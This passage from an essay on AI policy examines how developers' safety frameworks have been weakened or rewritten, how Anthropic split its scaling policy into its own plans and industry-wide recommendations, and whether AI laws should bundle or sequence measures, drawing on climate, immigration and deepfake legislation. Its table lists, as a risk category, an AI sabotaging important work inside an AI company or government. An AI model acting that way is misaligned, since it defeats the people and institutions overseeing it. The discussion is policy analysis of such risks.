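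Still, the gaps are largest where a clear promise would restrict what a company can do. The Seoul signatories had agreed to define when a risk becomes intolerable. Yet every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and many used words such as "severe" with no way to measure them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions like pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

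Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. Each of those practices was acceptable to at least one developer, so the low scores can't all be due to measures that no company would accept. But a company might accept any one of them and still refuse the full set because of the combined burden.

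### How promises change after companies make them

A company can also weaken a promise by rewriting it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' safety frameworks. Of the substantive changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework.

That figure leaves out 173 new commitments that companies added in the same revisions. If these count as improvements, just under half of all the changes were for the worse. An AI model did most of the initial coding and Zhu reviewed the results, so no second person checked them independently.

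Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Zhu compared each change with the company's own announcement or list of changes, and found that companies had not clearly identified 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. In many of these cases, the company had mentioned the general subject without saying what it had changed.

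In its first framework, for example, OpenAI promised to continue enabling outside research and government access. In the second version, it left outside evaluation to its own discretion, and it did not include this change in its twelve-item list of changes. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly as a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. It later removed the number, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

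California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to publish a justification when they make substantive changes to their frameworks. Zhu argues that regulators should also require a list of every changed commitment, because a general justification can hide a lot. Such a list would be especially useful for packages of commitments, since a company can praise a new framework as a whole while dropping its least convenient parts.

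### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company splitting up its own commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original policy as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with two lists, one of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

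Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July version, sets the two side by side:

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current filters, access controls and security, or improve them | Make a strong case that users and thieves won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
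| Replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses | Make the same case for well-funded attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |
| Sabotage important work inside an AI company or government | Publish its assessment of the risk | Make a strong case that the AI won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automate AI research, or speed it up dramatically | Run ambitious security projects and keep central records of AI development | Protect models even from hostile states and the company's own chief executive |

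The costly promises are mostly in the right-hand column. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that protection against theft by hostile states used to be one of Anthropic's own future commitments, and that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its danger levels had been hard to apply, because tests of biological knowledge could no longer show that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. The policy also states that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

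The last argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that wants to keep releasing models. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the loss of the pause commitment, because losing it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the new policy. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and since 2024 the old policy had let it relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. They think it is better to admit the limits of a promise than to leave one in place that the company won't honour.

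They also identify a perverse incentive in the old policy. If reaching a danger level triggered a pause or very expensive safeguards, Anthropic had a reason to conclude it had not reached that level. Under the new policy, it can report a high risk without having to stop. That may produce more honest reports, but a report protects the public less than a pause would.

Splitting the policy will almost certainly improve Anthropic's record of keeping its promises, because the company has turned the hardest ones into recommendations. A study like Wang and colleagues' could find higher compliance even if Anthropic had become no safer. To measure the effect on safety, researchers would need to compare what Anthropic does, such as how well it protects its models, with what it would probably have done under the old policy.

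Some of the new promises have already changed. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to approve outside reviewers of its risk reports. In July it replaced its promise to share unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance with a promise to share them with at least 200 employees, saying that some of the material was too sensitive to circulate so widely. The first change strengthened oversight and the second weakened it, though both were small compared with the February rewrite.

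Other companies could follow Anthropic in dropping their pause commitments without adopting its risk reports. Williams and Freund worry about this because many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The old package may therefore have helped maintain standards at other companies, even if Anthropic would not have kept every part of it.

### Agreeing to slow down, and disagreeing about when

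Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. If it has a clear lead in developing an AI that can automate research, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its leading rivals can make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs.

The second promise is a form of issue linkage. Anthropic offers the demanding measure on condition that its competitors adopt it too, which removes much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. If several companies adopted similar policies, each could respond to the others without signing a joint agreement. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply, and a competitor that keeps its safeguards secret can't trigger the promise, however good they are.

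Rugaber and colleagues describe Amodei as one of the most outspoken supporters of slowing AI development. At the White House in September, Amodei said AI's risks were very real and how to address them was "still under discussion". The accord set up audits and board committees, but none of its main steps set a point at which companies would have to slow down.

Choosing that point is hard even for one company. Anthropic's policy has a danger level for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to reach it is for the pace of progress to double, with AI as a likely cause. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the pace, they would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

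Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". In the July revision, Anthropic decided that AI speeding up research would not meet the threshold if other sources of progress slowed down and left the overall pace unchanged. Another developer could reasonably disagree, since AI would by then be doing much of the work and progress might jump once the slowdown eased.

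Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties, probably governments, to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether the case is good enough. Until then, outside auditors or standards bodies could make some of these decisions through voluntary schemes. Companies could also sign the principle now and argue about the measurement later, but a promise to slow down at an undefined point is easy to sign, and each company could keep deciding that it had not reached that point.

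## Does passing the agreed part first help the contested part?

Passing the agreed part first can help the contested part if the early law makes the later one cheaper or creates groups that want it. Climate policy in Germany and California seems to have worked this way. But a US climate law built on the same theory won few defenders, and in US immigration policy even the less disputed part failed to pass. AI laws are too recent to settle the question.

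People who favour starting small argue that a modest law gives an agency experience, produces information about AI companies and gives some groups a reason to defend and extend the law. Others argue that passing it uses up legislators' attention, gives up a popular measure that could have helped the contested one pass, and lets companies say the problem is solved. A mild measure may also make voters hope they can avoid a more burdensome one.

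The two sides disagree about the chance that liability passes alone, which the sponsor's inequality treated as fixed. In the earlier example, bundling made sense only if liability was worth more than 10. That threshold would rise to 20 if passing incident reporting first doubled liability's chance to 20%, and fall to 8 if it halved the chance to 5%.

### Subsidies first, carbon prices later

Many economists think pricing carbon emissions is the cheapest way to cut them, but voters and industries notice the costs. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, Meckling, Sterner and Wagner argue that California and the European Union addressed this problem by supporting clean technology first. That support made the technology cheaper and built up businesses that stood to gain from further cuts. It also risked giving some companies excessive profits and locking governments into poor policies.

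Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, describe four barriers to strict climate policy: high costs, opposition from groups that would lose from it, weak institutions, and competition from places with looser rules. An early policy helps if it lowers one of these barriers without raising another.

In 2000, Germany guaranteed renewable energy producers a fixed price and a connection to the grid. At the time, solar power needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour. The guarantee attracted manufacturers and investors from outside the traditional power industry, who became a political counterweight to the large utilities. As costs fell, Germany raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 20% to 30%, and later set a target of at least 80% for 2050. California also raised its targets, and its green businesses helped defend the state's climate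 law against a 2010 ballot initiative.

So many people installed solar panels under the German policy that the surcharge on electricity bills rose by almost half in 2013, and the government had to reform the scheme. By 2016 more than 2,100 companies were at least partly exempt from the surcharge, which probably kept heavy industry from fighting the policy. Such concessions can be hard to withdraw, but European power companies, which at first received free emission permits, later had to buy them at auction.

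Pahle and colleagues chose Germany and California because they were among the world's leaders, so these cases can't show how often the approach fails. *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022), a broader study, examined 15 countries that had adopted a national carbon price. In 12 of them, the carbon price tended to come after all seven other types of climate policy, including subsidies, regulation and public information. Countries that already had a wider range of policies also tended to start with a higher carbon price.

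The order alone doesn't prove that the early policies helped. A government that already plans a carbon price may subsidise alternatives to prepare for it. Linsenmeier and colleagues found that several of the largest emitters had adopted a similar range of policies without then adopting a national carbon price. In the countries that did adopt one, the sequence took an average of 5 to 18 years, depending on the country. That would be too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years.

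Early policies may also change public opinion. *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues, 2023) surveyed Swiss voters just before a June 2021 referendum on a climate law. People who thought earlier climate policies had worked were more willing to accept higher carbon prices, and the link was strongest among conservatives and people who did not see climate change as a pressing issue. But voters narrowly rejected the law, and people who like climate policy may also be more inclined to think past policies worked.

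### A climate law that won few defenders

The designers of the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 hoped to repeat the German pattern. The law subsidised factories for batteries, solar panels and electric vehicles, many of them in Republican districts, and its supporters expected the beneficiaries to protect it. In 2025 Congress cut deeply into its grants and loans and set earlier end dates for many of its tax credits.

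In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd compared counties that received clean-energy factories with similar counties that did not. They found no sign that the factories won votes for the Democrats in the 2024 presidential election. They also interviewed people near two Ford battery plants, in Michigan and Kentucky. Nearly everyone welcomed the jobs, but most didn't think federal support had been essential.

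Many of the people who would benefit from the plant had not yet been hired, while neighbours who disliked its construction already lived there and could vote. In Marshall, Michigan, three challengers who campaigned against local officials' support for the plant won their primary by wide margins. The problem is harder for AI safety rules, because nobody knows who would have been hurt in an accident that a rule prevented.

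Politicians who did see the benefits still gave them up. In 2024 a group of House Republicans wrote to the Speaker asking to keep the clean-energy tax credits. According to Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex*, all 14 signers still in Congress voted for the 2025 budget bill, which cut the credits. That bill also contained the ban on state AI laws. The signers might have saved the credits in a separate vote, but they were unwilling to defeat their party's main bill to do so.

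Even if the agreed part passes first and succeeds, the contested part still has to be done. In *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used an economic model of the United States to compare starting with subsidies and starting with penalties. In the model, starting with subsidies still required later penalties of about the same size to reach the same long-term result.

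Transparency rules for AI companies are also only a partial match for green subsidies. Subsidies fund an industry that can then lobby for more, but almost nobody makes money from disclosure rules. An audit requirement comes closer, since it creates a profession with an interest in keeping the requirement. But auditors might resist tougher standards for their own work, much as subsidised industries resist losing their subsidies.

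### The immigration bill that waited for a bigger one

The DREAM Act would have offered legal status to people brought to the United States illegally as children, if they went to college or served in the military. Congressional Research Service's *Unauthorized Alien Students* describes such bills as historically less controversial than legal status for most unauthorised immigrants. Congress tried to pass the measure alone, inside comprehensive immigration bills and as part of a defence bill:

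| Date | How Congress considered it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | In a comprehensive bill | Passed the Senate, but went no further |
| June 2007 | In a comprehensive bill | Blocked in the Senate, 46–53 |
| October 2007 | Alone | Blocked in the Senate, 52–44 |
| September 2010 | As a planned amendment to the defence bill | Senate blocked the defence bill, 56–43 |
| December 2010 | Alone | Passed the House, 216–198; blocked in the Senate, 55–41 |
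| June 2013 | In a comprehensive bill | Passed the Senate, 68–32; no House vote |

(The blocked Senate votes needed 60 in favour.)

The two votes in 2007 are the fairest comparison, because they took place in the same Senate four months apart. On its own, the DREAM Act got six more votes than the comprehensive bill, but still fell short. The 2010 defence bill is a poor test of the DREAM Act's popularity, since Democrats also wanted to use the bill to let gay people serve openly in the military. The Migration Policy Institute's *Midterm Elections Generate Rush of Immigration Measures* reports that every Republican senator who had previously backed the DREAM Act supported the party's position against adding it.

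Both sides of the immigration debate used the DREAM Act as a bargaining chip. Dissent's *The Dreamers’ Movement Comes of Age* reports that in 2010 national immigration groups supported it mainly as part of comprehensive reform, while many young activists wanted it passed by itself. Ten young immigrants went on hunger strike outside Senator Chuck Schumer's office to demand a separate bill, according to Feet in 2 Worlds' *Should Immigration Activists Go All In or Bet on a Smaller Prize*. Republicans wanted border security in exchange for the Act. The Los Angeles Times' *Dream Act’s failure in Senate derails immigration agenda* (2010) quotes Senator Lindsey Graham as saying, "It will never be done as a stand-alone".

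Support also became more partisan while advocates waited. The Migration Policy Institute counted five senators who moved from no to yes between the stand-alone votes of 2007 and 2010, four of them Democrats, and five others who stopped supporting the bill, four of them Republicans. In 2012 President Barack Obama gave many of the same people temporary protection from deportation without legislation from Congress, but a later president could try to end it.

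By the end of 2013 neither strategy had produced a law. This history is a reason not to assume that a popular measure will stay available while its supporters hold out for more. It doesn't show whether passing the DREAM Act first would have helped or hurt wider reform, because Congress never passed the act. The DREAM Act also had less agreement behind it than incident reporting has, since it never had the 60 Senate votes it needed to pass on its own.

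### What followed the Take It Down Act

Congress passed a narrow AI measure, the Take It Down Act, in 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Senate passed it unanimously in February, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Victory for Survivors or Bittersweet News*. President Trump signed it in May.

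Although the act covered one subject, it combined a criminal ban with a removal duty. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, had long wanted the ban but could not support the act because of the removal duty. Its president, Mary Anne Franks, called that duty a "poison pill", according to *Trump signs the Take It Down Act into law*. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that the removal deadline would burden small platforms and threaten encrypted services. But hardly anyone in Congress contested the duty, so it did not endanger the bill.

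Two related bills have had different results since then. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act, which would make platforms remove unauthorised AI imitations of people, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill covers a wider range of content than the Take It Down Act, but senators had introduced it before that act became law.

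The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, is still stuck in the House after passing the Senate in January. It would allow damages of $150,000, or $250,000 in cases linked to assault, stalking or harassment, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports that Hilton went back in November to ask for a vote.

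The House's delay on the DEFIANCE Act is consistent with the Take It Down Act having convinced members that the problem was solved. But the House also ignored a version of the DEFIANCE Act that the Senate passed in 2024, before the Take It Down Act became law. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays a report that Republican leaders were holding the bill back to deny Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a possible presidential candidate, a success. That explanation comes from unnamed sources, but it fits the delay at least as well.

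The Take It Down Act did not make its sponsors more willing to regulate AI in general. Senator Ted Cruz, who wrote it, led the Senate effort to ban state AI laws a few weeks after Trump signed the act.

### Transparency now, or stronger limits at once?

Anthropic is the best-known supporter of starting with transparency. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, its chief executive Dario Amodei argues that disclosure laws will show how serious the risks are, and that legislators can then write stricter rules for the dangers that turn out to be real. Agencies also need years to build expertise, as Bullock points out, which is another reason to act early.

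In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the gradual approach. They want governments to agree to stop the development of more capable AI because they expect that the first superhuman system would kill everyone. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned in 2024 that the usual political process would reduce legislation to ineffective compromises.

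The twenty organisations that wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 took a position between these two. They wanted binding rules in the first federal law but did not ask for a halt.

Much of this disagreement is about timing and evidence. Amodei's plan works if disclosure reveals a danger while there is still time to legislate. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a clear warning will come in time. If they are right, a sequence that takes even five years is too late, however much support it builds. But a demand for an international halt also needs allies and competent agencies, and it isn't obvious where these would come from without earlier laws.

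The record so far slightly favours starting with transparency, since Illinois required audits ten months after California settled for disclosure. Opponents who said a weak law would end the discussion were wrong, at least about audits. But alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model also helped the audit requirement pass, and no state has yet gone on to impose liability for catastrophic harm or a release ban.

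### Should one agenda cover present and future harms?

A related dispute is whether to campaign on deepfakes, discrimination and catastrophic risk together. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two coauthors criticised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, saying it dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored harm that AI systems were already causing. If they are right that one concern displaces the other, a joint campaign could weaken the part legislators are readiest to act on.

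Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about them, but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Voters can evidently care about both, but legislators are more constrained, because a committee that spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on another.

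The AI cases suggest that a joint agenda works better when neither group has to give something up for the other to gain. Connecticut's 2026 law met that condition and passed easily, while the Great American AI Act put state child-safety laws at risk and lost potential allies.

### Triggers, sunsets and parallel bills

Legislators can also choose an option between bundling and splitting, such as a trigger, which puts a contested duty into law but activates it only when a condition is met. For example, an AI law might require outside audits once a model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

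There is little evidence that triggers win over opponents. The 2007 immigration bill failed even though, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 110th Congress > Senate > Vote 235*, it would have delayed legal status until the government met targets for border fences, patrols and detention space. Triggers also create an incentive to avoid finding that the condition has been met, as critics observed of Anthropic's old safety policy, so an outside body would have to make that decision. EU negotiators considered a trigger for the AI Act's high-risk rules and chose fixed dates instead.

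A fixed start date in the future is simpler, but it gives opponents time to fight the measure. Colorado's duty of care was dropped before it took effect, and the next test will be whether the Illinois audit requirement lasts until the audits are due in 2028.

Review dates have a better record in at least one field. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and required governments to reassess the limits starting in 1990 and at least every four years after that. In 1990 governments agreed to end use of these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Better science and cheaper substitutes were probably the main reasons, but the scheduled reviews gave governments a regular occasion to act on them. AI legislators could easily copy this, though a review achieves little if nobody has to vote on its conclusions.

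**Sunset clauses** end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. They can help a contested measure pass, but the measure may not be renewed. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, and Congress let it lapse in 2004. Congress did make permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act that were due to expire. Security agencies were using those powers and could argue for them. In an AI law, a sunset clause would be safer on preemption than on a safety duty, which would lapse if Congress did nothing.

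**Parallel bills** keep two measures separate but move them together. In 2016 California extended its carbon targets in one bill and strengthened protections for polluted communities in another. Each bill would take effect only if the other did, so the two were effectively bundled. This approach worked because the same majority supported both bills.

Without such a clause, parallel bills depend on trust. In 2021 Democrats in Congress planned to pass a popular infrastructure bill alongside a much larger bill on social spending and climate. Progressives in the House delayed the infrastructure bill for months to protect the larger one, but most eventually voted for it. Six voted no in November because they feared that passing it would lose them their leverage. The larger bill collapsed in December, when Senator Joe Manchin refused to support it, and a much smaller version became the Inflation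 Reduction Act the following August. The six were right that they would lose leverage, but if the other progressives had also voted no, the infrastructure bill might have failed too.
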